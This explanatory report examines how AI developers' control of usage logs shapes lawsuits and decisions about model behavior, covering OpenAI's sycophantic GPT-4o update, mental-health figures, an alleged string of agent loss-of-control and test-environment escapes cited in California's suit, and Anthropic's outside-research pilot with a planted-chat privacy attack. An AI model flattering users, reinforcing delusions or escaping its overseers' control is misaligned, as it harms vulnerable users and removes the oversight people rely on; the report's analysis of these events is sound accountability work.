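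The first step of the test requires a judge who hasn't seen the logs to guess whether they could prove the claim, so part of the original problem remains. The company also knows far more than anyone else about the risks it reports. The formula counts risks to the company, so a stranger's privacy matters only to the extent that a breach would harm the company. That is a serious omission when the evidence consists of other people's conversations.

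### Twenty million conversations

The largest dispute over chatbot logs arose in a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The Times alleged that the companies had trained models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduced them. The logs could show how often ChatGPT reproduced articles for ordinary users, rather than for lawyers trying to make it do so.

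OpenAI first let the publishers search its training data on computers it controlled. Cen and colleagues report that the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine in November 2024. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure and file names, and blamed the loss on improper handling of the system. The next day, nearly a year after they sued, the publishers learned that OpenAI had not been preserving ChatGPT's output logs.

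In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated users' expectations and conflicted with privacy laws. Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege" that would protect conversations with a chatbot somewhat like those with a lawyer. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June. The parties later agreed to end the general duty to preserve new logs as of September 26, but OpenAI kept the logs it had already saved.

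The publishers then asked OpenAI for a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of these had nothing to do with the case and offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. According to Cen and colleagues, the case was still in discovery that spring, with no ruling on the merits.

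The whole sample is much more useful than a selection from it. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples, along with the total needed to calculate the rate. Under OpenAI's alternative, the publishers would have had to rely on OpenAI's search to find those examples. The sample is also about 20 times the size of WildChat and comes from ChatGPT itself.

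OpenAI's privacy objection still has merit. Millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit could not realistically argue against the order, and removing names doesn't always hide who is speaking in a conversation about an illness or a divorce. The court relied on removing identifying details and on a protective order that limits who can see the logs and for what purpose. Those limits protect users, but they also prevent a researcher from using the same 20 million conversations to study delusions. Cen and colleagues note that OpenAI has used people's conversations to train its models, which weakens its position as a defender of their privacy but doesn't make that privacy less important.

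### One user's record

A user's own conversations can come from the user's device instead of the developer. After Adam Raine died in April 2025, the boy's father found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his son's phone. The family printed more than 3,000 pages of them and sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, which quotes the conversations in sequence, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did.

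The family could use that record to show how the chatbot's replies changed over several months, but not whether other teenagers had received similar replies or what OpenAI knew about the risk when it released the model. Those facts would have to come from OpenAI. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called on the company in September 2025 to analyze what had happened with Raine. That left the inquiry to OpenAI, which held the evidence and had an interest in the result.

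In its November 2025 response, OpenAI argued that the family's complaint had quoted selectively and that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company filed the transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. Both sides had the same conversations, so the judge could check each side's quotations against the full text, but the public could not.

This kind of reconstruction depends on luck. If Adam had deleted the chats or used a temporary one, or if the phone had stayed locked, the family might have had nothing to quote. They would then have needed a court order to learn what the chatbot had written, and might not have known they had reason to seek one.

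### What California's suit might bring out

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. He had begun investigating after the attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its practices amount to a public nuisance.

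*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public had not heard about these incidents before the lawsuit, although California already had a law for reporting AI incidents, SB 53. Few if any of them would count as losses of control under that law unless somebody was hurt.

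Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents it knew of. The company reportedly answered subpoenas with published material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one. It accuses the state of singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found. No court has yet decided which account is right, but the dispute shows that even a state with subpoena power may have to sue to see a company's incident records.

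If the case reaches discovery, the state could seek a full list of the incidents, the agents' logs and staff messages about the incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored signs that agents had escaped their test environment in the weeks before the attack, and dated internal messages could confirm or refute that. The list would be the closest thing so far to the FDA's file of antidepressant trials, at least for one company and one kind of failure, though it would include only incidents that OpenAI had detected.

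The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, but a court could find far more violations if it counted every misleading statement or misled customer separately. The evidence may matter more than the penalties, particularly to legislators deciding whether SB 53's definition is too narrow.

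### When the evidence arrives

Courts are better at establishing what a company did than at warning people about its current models. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued Meta in July 2023 for training its Llama models on pirated books. Meta's representative testified that the company could not find evidence of what it had downloaded. Logs of a former employee's downloads turned up in April 2025. In June the judge ruled for Meta on fair use. Only in September did Meta search another store of files, which contained direct evidence of downloads it had previously denied.

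The authors knew to ask for two other internal databases only because a document Meta had handed over linked to them. The late evidence might not have changed the fair use ruling, which depended on whether the authors had shown harm to the market for their books, but it persuaded the judge in November 2025 to allow more discovery.

Many cases end before outsiders learn much. Cen and colleagues found that parties often settled after court-ordered disclosure exposed clear flaws. A settlement can compensate the person who sued and push the company to fix the fault, but it avoids the trial where the evidence would have become public. Someone else with the same complaint may then have to fight for the same documents.

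Even a claimant who wins access may get old evidence. In the New York Times case, Judge Stein upheld the order to hand over the 20 million conversations just over two years after the newspaper sued, and the newest conversations dated from November 2024. They can show how ChatGPT treated the publishers' articles up to then, but they include nothing from the models OpenAI has released since.

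## How control of the evidence shapes decisions about model behavior

Developers replace their models much faster than courts rule, and they choose each replacement mostly using their own evidence. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. OpenAI's exclusive access to data on how people used each version gives it power only if the data helps it prevail over people who want the model to behave differently.

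### Where evidence enters the decision

People want different things from the same model. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million weekly users, one default personality "can't capture every preference." The company wants people to keep using ChatGPT and paying for it, but it also wants to avoid harm and lawsuits. An operator wants the model its product relies on not to change suddenly. A paying customer may want to keep a version that suits their work, while someone on the free plan mostly gets the default. Members of the public who never use a chatbot may still have a stake in how it behaves, because they have a relative who talks to one all night.

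Suppose a developer must choose between a warm version of its chatbot and a cooler one. Most users enjoy the warm version and come back more often, but it plays along with a few people's delusions. The developer can't decide from data alone how much weight those few people deserve, but its control of the evidence can still affect the decision at several points.

The developer first chooses what to measure, and that choice can determine which version of a chatbot looks better, since a warm version brings more users back but a cool one reinforces fewer delusions. The developer then runs the comparison, and a two-week trial will miss a harm that takes three months to develop. Someone has to interpret the result, and may have to weigh a good metric against a tester's unease. If the developer doesn't announce the change, users may not realize that the chatbot is treating them differently. When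 people object and cite individual cases, the developer can respond with aggregate figures that they cannot check. A developer therefore has more control over the evidence than the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model, which could hide what it had found but could not decide what to look for.

### The update that flattered everyone

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes most of these steps for an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

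During training, OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them with several "reward signals," and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

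When OpenAI then reviewed the update, its standard tests of the model's behavior generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It had to weigh the good results against a few testers' impressions, and it chose to release the update.

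*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds details missing from OpenAI's account. Users in the A/B test were more likely to return to this version every day, and the rate of return had become an important measure at the company. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the version was too eager to continue the conversation and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, while OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both statements could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review, but an outsider would need the messages and their dates to find out.

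Users noticed the problem almost immediately. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe," and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had far more data than its critics, but the data led it to the wrong decision. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that a company can make this kind of mistake without training a model to keep people coming back. Releasing only the updates that improve retention has much the same effect. Suppose engineers who aren't trying to add flattery make ten versions that vary at random in helpfulness and flattery, and each quality typically shifts the daily return rate by one percentage point. The version with the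 highest return rate will beat the average by about 2.2 points, and on average half of that lead will come from flattery. After five such updates, flattery would have added more than five points to the return rate.

### What the complaints did not fix

Public complaints worked quickly in April because anyone could recognize the fault in a single reply and post a screenshot. They were much less effective against the March version that OpenAI restored. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates, including that one, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in math, science and coding.

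Altman and other executives had been receiving strange emails since March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The executives passed these warnings on to staff. But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet looking for self-harm or psychological distress, even though the company held logs that could have shown how many people were in trouble.

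OpenAI had another warning from research it had commissioned, in which its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. The researchers suggested nudging people to take breaks during very long sessions. The study was public, but only OpenAI could make that change to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some of the researchers' colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed, and that OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe harm.

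After the April rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B results looked good, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce subtle changes along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether an announcement appears, but not whether OpenAI has ever blocked a launch on a tester's instinct, because a blocked version never reaches them.

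People outside the company can test a released model for sycophancy. Anthropic developed such a test in 2022, and Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, later wrote that a check could cost less than $10 in computing power. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, published in May 2025, Adler asked whether OpenAI had really fixed the model, since a company that hadn't run the right tests before release might also be wrong about having repaired it.

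### Half a million people with signs of psychosis

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusions, and some users complained that it was cold. On October 14, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which had made it less enjoyable for many people without such problems. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports his conclusion that the company could safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues." He said it would allow erotica for verified adults in December.

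OpenAI published its supporting figures 13 days later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Fall in undesired replies in real use, since August | Fall in undesired replies to hard cases, compared with GPT-4o (clinicians' ratings) | Acceptable replies in automated tests, previous GPT-5 and new version |
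|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

Only a developer could have produced the first column, because a random sample of 5,000 users would typically include only three or four people with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledged that because these cases are so rare, small changes in method could alter the figures considerably. It also said that the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

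The improvements are harder to interpret because OpenAI's main figure was a fall of 65% to 80% in undesired replies, and it did not say how common those replies had been in real use. A 65% fall could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 60% to 21%. If each of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania received one reply that mattered, about 20,000 of them would get an undesired one in the first case and 118,000 in the second. Altman's word "mitigated" would fit the first case much better. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, but they were judging deliberately difficult conversations and comparing the new model with an older one, so their figures don't contradict OpenAI's.

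Adler responded in a New York Times essay, which DT Next's *Moral hazard* reprints in condensed form. Adler argued that if OpenAI believed it was ready to bring back erotica, the company should prove that it was. Adler noted that OpenAI had given no historical figures to show whether its users' problems had become less common, and called on it to publish regular reports on mental health, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other safety data.

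OpenAI may not have had figures for the spring, because it wasn't searching for distress then. But it could probably have run its new classifiers on a sample of older chats that users hadn't deleted. The results would have been better evidence than figures from a single week or month in the autumn.

Writing for Georgetown Law (2025), three former officials of US consumer protection agencies objected that OpenAI had not explained why it measured psychosis but not substance abuse, described its method in detail, or committed to regular updates. OpenAI had also warned that later figures might not be comparable. Casey Newton nevertheless welcomed the release in his newsletter Platformer, as it gave the public its first real idea of the scale of the problem. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published four months later, described new safeguards but gave no new prevalence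 figures.

### What later tests could confirm

Outsiders have since confirmed that newer models respond better. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of models in the ChatGPT app and through the API, found that in the app, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. It also found substantial levels of bad behavior in the updated models.

Transluce, which evaluates AI models, published a much larger test in August 2026. In it, 157 simulated users in crisis held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from several developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized information about real conversations, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic.

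These results support the direction of OpenAI's claim. They can't confirm the 65% figure, because it describes replies to real users. They also can't show that the remaining risk was low enough to relax the restrictions. Transluce had to test the older models through the API because their developers had removed them from the consumer apps, so nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the comparison with GPT-4o as most people experienced it.

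Outside testing can also show that an advertised safeguard doesn't work. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parental alerts arrived. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual roleplay. The testers didn't need OpenAI's logs for either result, but they would need them to learn how many alerts had failed for real users.

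OpenAI never introduced the erotic mode. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported in March that the company had postponed it indefinitely and planned long-term research on the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. Investors doubted that it was worth the risk to OpenAI's reputation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reported that the company's well-being advisory board had unanimously opposed the plan and that OpenAI's age-detection system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

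OpenAI may not have had that error rate when Altman made the announcement in October. Still, the objections that seem to have mattered most came from people with inside knowledge of the product or money invested in it. Adler had publicly asked for better evidence five months earlier, but he had none of OpenAI's test results to use in his argument.

### One user in a thousand

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models had the warmth and creative ability people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

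That percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users that February, so if it was counting weekly users, 0.1% would be about 900,000 people. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) also points out that the company had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers. Free users were part of the total but could not choose the model. If one user in 20 had been able to choose it, 2% of those users would have been doing so each day. OpenAI also wrote that the vast majority of usage had "shifted" to GPT-5.2, but free users had no choice.

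The share of users on a model also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 social media posts about the earlier removal. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o. Other people had spent months learning its quirks and building their work around it, and one called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business." Paying customers in particular saw the choice of model as a right. A user quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* calls GPT-4o "a vital accessibility aid."

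*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 30% concerned people's experiences with the model or their trust in OpenAI. In other posts, users objected to the short notice, or to OpenAI's practice of switching some conversations away from the model the user had picked. OpenAI had said in October that it did this to send sensitive conversations to safer models.

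All of this comes from people who cared enough to post, so it can't show how many users felt the same way. OpenAI could compare the posts with its usage data, while users had only the posts and one percentage. Users could still test some of their own claims. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) examined the complaint that GPT-4o's successors had lost their empathy and found that empathy was not what had changed.

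GPT-4o's record with people in crisis was also a safety argument for retiring it, and users' intense attachment to it may have been a reason to remove it rather than keep it. In its notice, OpenAI instead cited usage and improvements to the newer models. It did not say whether the remaining users were unusually vulnerable or how they fared, which would have been more relevant to the decision than their number. Users who wanted to argue that GPT-4o helped them had no way to get this information.

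### Operators get more time

OpenAI let businesses keep GPT-4o longer than individual subscribers. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that customers on OpenAI's Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, seven weeks longer than other ChatGPT users. OpenAI made no change to the API at that point and promised notice of any later retirement. An operator using the API could therefore keep offering GPT-4o to its own users after individual ChatGPT subscribers had lost it.

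Operators can also negotiate with the developer, as the large companies that helped design Anthropic's new data controls did. They may also know things about their users that the developer doesn't. An insurer, for example, can see whether a customer who followed its assistant's advice later had a claim rejected. But an operator sees only its own product. If its assistant starts flattering customers, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is its own instructions or a change in the underlying model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that results from the same API endpoint had changed within two months, so an operator's tests can go out of date even if the operator changes nothing.

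Two early cases show who made the final decision. Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, used OpenAI's technology in 2020, and its staff knew that many users fell in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI researcher, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbingly detailed guidance. In 2021, Adler's team found that another operator's role-playing game was producing sexual stories, some involving children, and that the AI had started some of them. One analysis classified more than 30% of players' conversations as explicitly lewd.

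Replika and OpenAI stopped working together, and OpenAI prohibited adult content on all products built with its models. Each operator had evidence about its own users, but OpenAI could compare the products and make a rule for all of them. Operators would not necessarily have used more influence to help users. Replika had begun charging for erotic messages, and some of the people upset by this said they needed their companions to cope with depression or suicidal feelings.

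### How much the evidence adds to ownership

OpenAI owns the model, so it would decide how ChatGPT behaves even if it published every figure it had. Keeping the evidence to itself makes it harder for other people to show that a decision was wrong. GPT-4o's users could have used a breakdown of the 0.1% to argue about how many people really depended on the model. With the rate of bad replies before and after August, Adler could have argued about whether "mitigated" was true. OpenAI would have had to answer both arguments, though it might have won them.

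Developers reply that they need this data to find and fix harms, and the cases strongly support them. OpenAI missed the scale of its users' distress in the spring of 2025 partly because it wasn't searching the logs for it. Once it searched them, it could measure rare problems, train the model to respond better and check the result in real use. A rule that stopped developers from analyzing conversations would make such fixes much harder. This is a good reason for OpenAI to have the data, but not for keeping everyone else from checking its analysis.

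Competition and public complaint limit developers less reliably. Complaints led OpenAI to reverse the April update within days and the first removal of GPT-4o within 24 hours. The update's fault was obvious in a screenshot, and the removal affected paying customers. Neither condition holds for someone who is slowly losing touch with reality and thinks the chatbot is wonderful. Competition can even work against safety. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year's end.

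Having better information doesn't prove that a company uses it selfishly. In April, OpenAI favored a version that brought people back more often, but it seems to have misread its numbers rather than knowingly chosen to harm anyone, and it published an embarrassing account of the mistake. In August it released a less flattering model that some customers disliked. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a test, developed with more than 80 mental health experts, that outsiders can run on OpenAI's models and its competitors'. The October announcement looks more self-serving, since Altman promised a product likely to attract subscribers before the company had published any evidence that it was safe. Altman may still have believed that the problem was under control, but the figures OpenAI chose to release were not enough for anyone else to tell whether it was.

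## Ways to open usage data to researchers, and their costs

Outsiders could have checked OpenAI's claim about mental health if they had been able to run their own queries on its conversation logs. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, Nicholas (2024) proposed three ways to give researchers more of this evidence. AI companies can publish transparency reports about how people use their products, users can donate their conversations, and companies can give researchers direct access to their data, perhaps by running searches on the researchers' behalf.

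Nicholas gives the example of a Google decision that nobody outside the company could assess. In 2024, after researchers found that chatbots often gave voters wrong information, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections. This may have prevented a lot of misinformation, or it may mainly have made it harder for people to learn how to vote. To judge which, researchers would need to know how many people had been asking Gemini about elections and what they asked.

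Transparency reports have advanced furthest since Nicholas wrote. No major AI company had then published meaningful figures on how people used its chatbot, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have all now done so. Nicholas also wanted companies to ask experts in fields such as health and finance which figures they needed, but the companies still mostly choose for themselves which questions to answer.

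Data donation has also grown, mainly through panels and public collections that outsiders run. In 2024, ChatGPT let users download their chats, while Gemini, Claude, Bing's chatbot and Grok did not. Nicholas suggested that companies build a tool for sharing chats with approved researchers, and that lawmakers protect researchers who collect donations without a company's help.

Facebook's treatment of the Ad Observer shows why researchers who collect data from volunteers might need protection. New York University researchers built this browser extension to let volunteers share the political ads they saw on Facebook. Facebook shut the project down in 2021, citing its terms of service and a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC replied that the settlement did not forbid the research and criticized Facebook for using it as a pretext.

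In 2024, Nicholas knew of no AI company that had given outside researchers direct access to usage data, and doubted whether any existing technique would protect users well enough. Anthropic tried giving outside researchers such access in 2026.

### Three outside studies of Claude

In 2026 Anthropic let three groups design studies of its conversation logs: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, which also reviews the company's risk reports. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

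Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, using the system formerly called Clio. Anthropic's researchers helped make the questions workable, and the groups tested them on WildChat, the public collection. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford and Oxford studies used chats with Claude, while METR's used sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. METR's sessions came from a period that included the release of a new model, so that METR could compare usage before and after.

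All the conversations came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, so the studies cover no business or API traffic. The researchers received descriptions of groups of similar conversations, the number of conversations in each group, and totals for questions with fixed answers, but they never saw the text of the conversations.

Anthropic's contracts with the groups let it review their work only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The contracts explicitly allow the groups to publish findings that are inconvenient for Anthropic. The groups had about 60 days to analyze the results before sending Anthropic a draft. Anthropic asked for some corrections to their description of its system.

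Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that staff read the description of every group of conversations before releasing it. They left in most descriptions of misuse but altered or removed those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards. This affected 1.9% of the groups in Stanford's study, 3.3% in Oxford's and 1.8% in METR's. The affected groups contained between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study. The Oxford figure excludes one question whose results Anthropic withheld entirely because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading.

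The Stanford researchers found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential work, work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. Users often ran into friction, but the friction frequently helped them work out what they wanted.

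In Oxford's early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. This doesn't show which came first, since a cheerful user may also get a warmer reply. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. These results depend on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI, and those estimates correlated with actual times from an earlier study.

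None of these findings is especially embarrassing for Anthropic, so the pilot has not really tested the company's promise to let outsiders publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic also chose three groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis and made the final decision about which data to share. Still, the Stanford group asked questions that Anthropic says it would not have thought of, and anyone can now download the results that all three groups received.

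### Mistakes that nobody can read

Claude sorts the conversations, and it can put many of them in the wrong category if a question is badly worded. A researcher would normally catch this by reading a sample, but nobody could read the conversations in the pilot, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes such errors hard to catch.

Anthropic's own researchers get around this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They could read the WildChat conversations and check Claude's answers against them, but WildChat contains more casual and creative chats than Claude's traffic does. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Anthropic ran them on Claude conversations.

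Questions about harm are especially likely to produce misleading answers. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong. Its descriptions can also exaggerate, so that ordinary legal guidance becomes "uncredentialed legal advice." Anthropic's published accuracy tests covered what conversations were about, not judgments about how Claude behaved or how users felt. The company therefore warns researchers not to use groups of these open-ended descriptions to measure how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

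A study of how often Claude encourages delusions would need such a classifier, and someone would have to check it against real conversations. A few outside researchers could do that under the controls that already apply to Anthropic's approved reviewers, reading perhaps a few hundred flagged chats and a few hundred others. This would let strangers read some users' conversations, which the pilot avoided. Without the check, outsiders would get an estimate of how often a serious harm occurs but have no good way to tell whether it was right.

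Researchers in the pilot also couldn't follow individual users over time, because each study drew its own random sample of conversations. If someone slid into a delusion over three months, researchers would see at most one strange chat and miss the gradual change. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis before supporting research that tracked the same users.

### Testing the privacy protections

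Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with a written account of the privacy harms it wanted to prevent. The harms included linking a named person to a conversation, learning a private fact about someone, exposing a small community, and revealing a company's secret plans. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more.

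The Imperial team could not identify any user, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy breach, since it did not point to any person or organization, but said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group for future studies.

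Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that this audit was too narrow. Using a local copy of the system and invented medical chats, they showed that someone who planted conversations could get it to reveal private details. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it announces the period a study covers only afterward and the planted chats would have to be picked at random from a huge volume of traffic. Both sides could be right, since the danger grows as more outsiders help design studies and know what Anthropic will ask and when.

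### Why privacy protection can hide rare harms

The minimum group size already hides some rare behavior, and raising it will hide more. If Anthropic drops any group with fewer than 50 conversations from a sample of 250,000, a harm that occurs in fewer than one conversation in 5,000 will disappear, even if the software puts every case in the same group. With a minimum of 100, the limit becomes one in 2,500. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small to publish, so a rare harm may end up under a description of something else.

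Google's search data shows how much a threshold can remove. European law requires the company to share anonymized data with rival search engines. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This and a second threshold removed 90% to 100% of distinct searches and 30% to 40% of total search volume. Only one company licensed the data, and it took a small sample. Chats vary in wording even more than searches do, so an exact-match rule would delete nearly all of them, but grouping chats by meaning loses much less.

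Differential privacy formally guarantees that adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the publisher chooses ε (epsilon). A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.5 the factor is about 1.65, so a published result gives little evidence of whether a particular person is in the data.

To publish a count this way, the company adds random noise to it. If each person contributes at most one record, the standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/ε:

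standard deviation of the noise = √2/ε ≈ 2.8 when ε = 0.5

About 95% of the time, the published count will be within 6 of the true one. A true count of 10,000 will usually come out between 9,994 and 10,006, which makes no practical difference. But a true count of 3 could come out anywhere from −3 to 9, and about one time in nine the published count will be zero or less, so a reader could not tell whether the harm had happened at all.

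Anthropic's system uses thresholds and does not add this noise. Its published counts are exact, but readers can sometimes work out a number it withheld. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration. The company doesn't treat this as a privacy breach unless it exposes something about an identifiable person or organization.

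Researchers at Google have developed alternatives with formal privacy guarantees. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a differentially private system for summarizing chatbot conversations and compares it with one modeled on Clio. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes another, which also uses secure hardware so that the company itself can see only the protected totals.

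Small samples hide rare harms as much as privacy protection does. If a harm affects one user in 100,000, a sample of 300,000 users will contain about three cases, and the noise added to protect privacy, 2.8 cases, will be nearly as large as the count. A sample of 10 million will contain about 100 cases. The noise will still be 2.8, but chance variation in who is sampled will be about 10, so the privacy protection would hardly affect the estimate. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could publish a useful figure for a very rare harm while protecting the privacy of everyone in the data.

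But breaking the 100 cases down by age, country and month would produce tiny counts again. The company would also have to count people instead of conversations, because if one person could contribute up to 50 conversations, the noise would have to be 50 times as large, with a standard deviation of about 141.

### Queries that travel while the records stay

The FDA's Sentinel system lets the agency study patients' records without collecting them. Health insurers and hospital networks keep the records on their own computers in a common format. The FDA sends each of them the same query, and they run it and return summary results.

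The FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to investigate dabigatran, a blood thinner that went on sale in the United States in 2010. Doctors had reported many cases of serious bleeding, but with no total to compare the reports with, nobody could tell whether the drug was worse than warfarin, an older treatment. In 2012 the FDA compared new users of each drug and found that bleeding did not appear to be more common with dabigatran. A later FDA study of older patients found that those taking dabigatran had more bleeding in the stomach and intestines than those taking warfarin, but fewer strokes and deaths. The 2012 comparison was therefore incomplete, but it was still much more informative than the doctors' reports alone.

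A regulator could send the same question to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and get back comparable counts, which no single developer can produce. But in Sentinel, an insurer holds the records of people who took dabigatran and has little reason to protect the drug's reputation. OpenAI would be querying data about its own product, so someone independent would need to check that it had searched the right conversations. Medical records also contain standard codes for diagnoses. Chats have no such labels for problems like delusions, so the regulator would have to give every company the same classifier and test it on each company's conversations.

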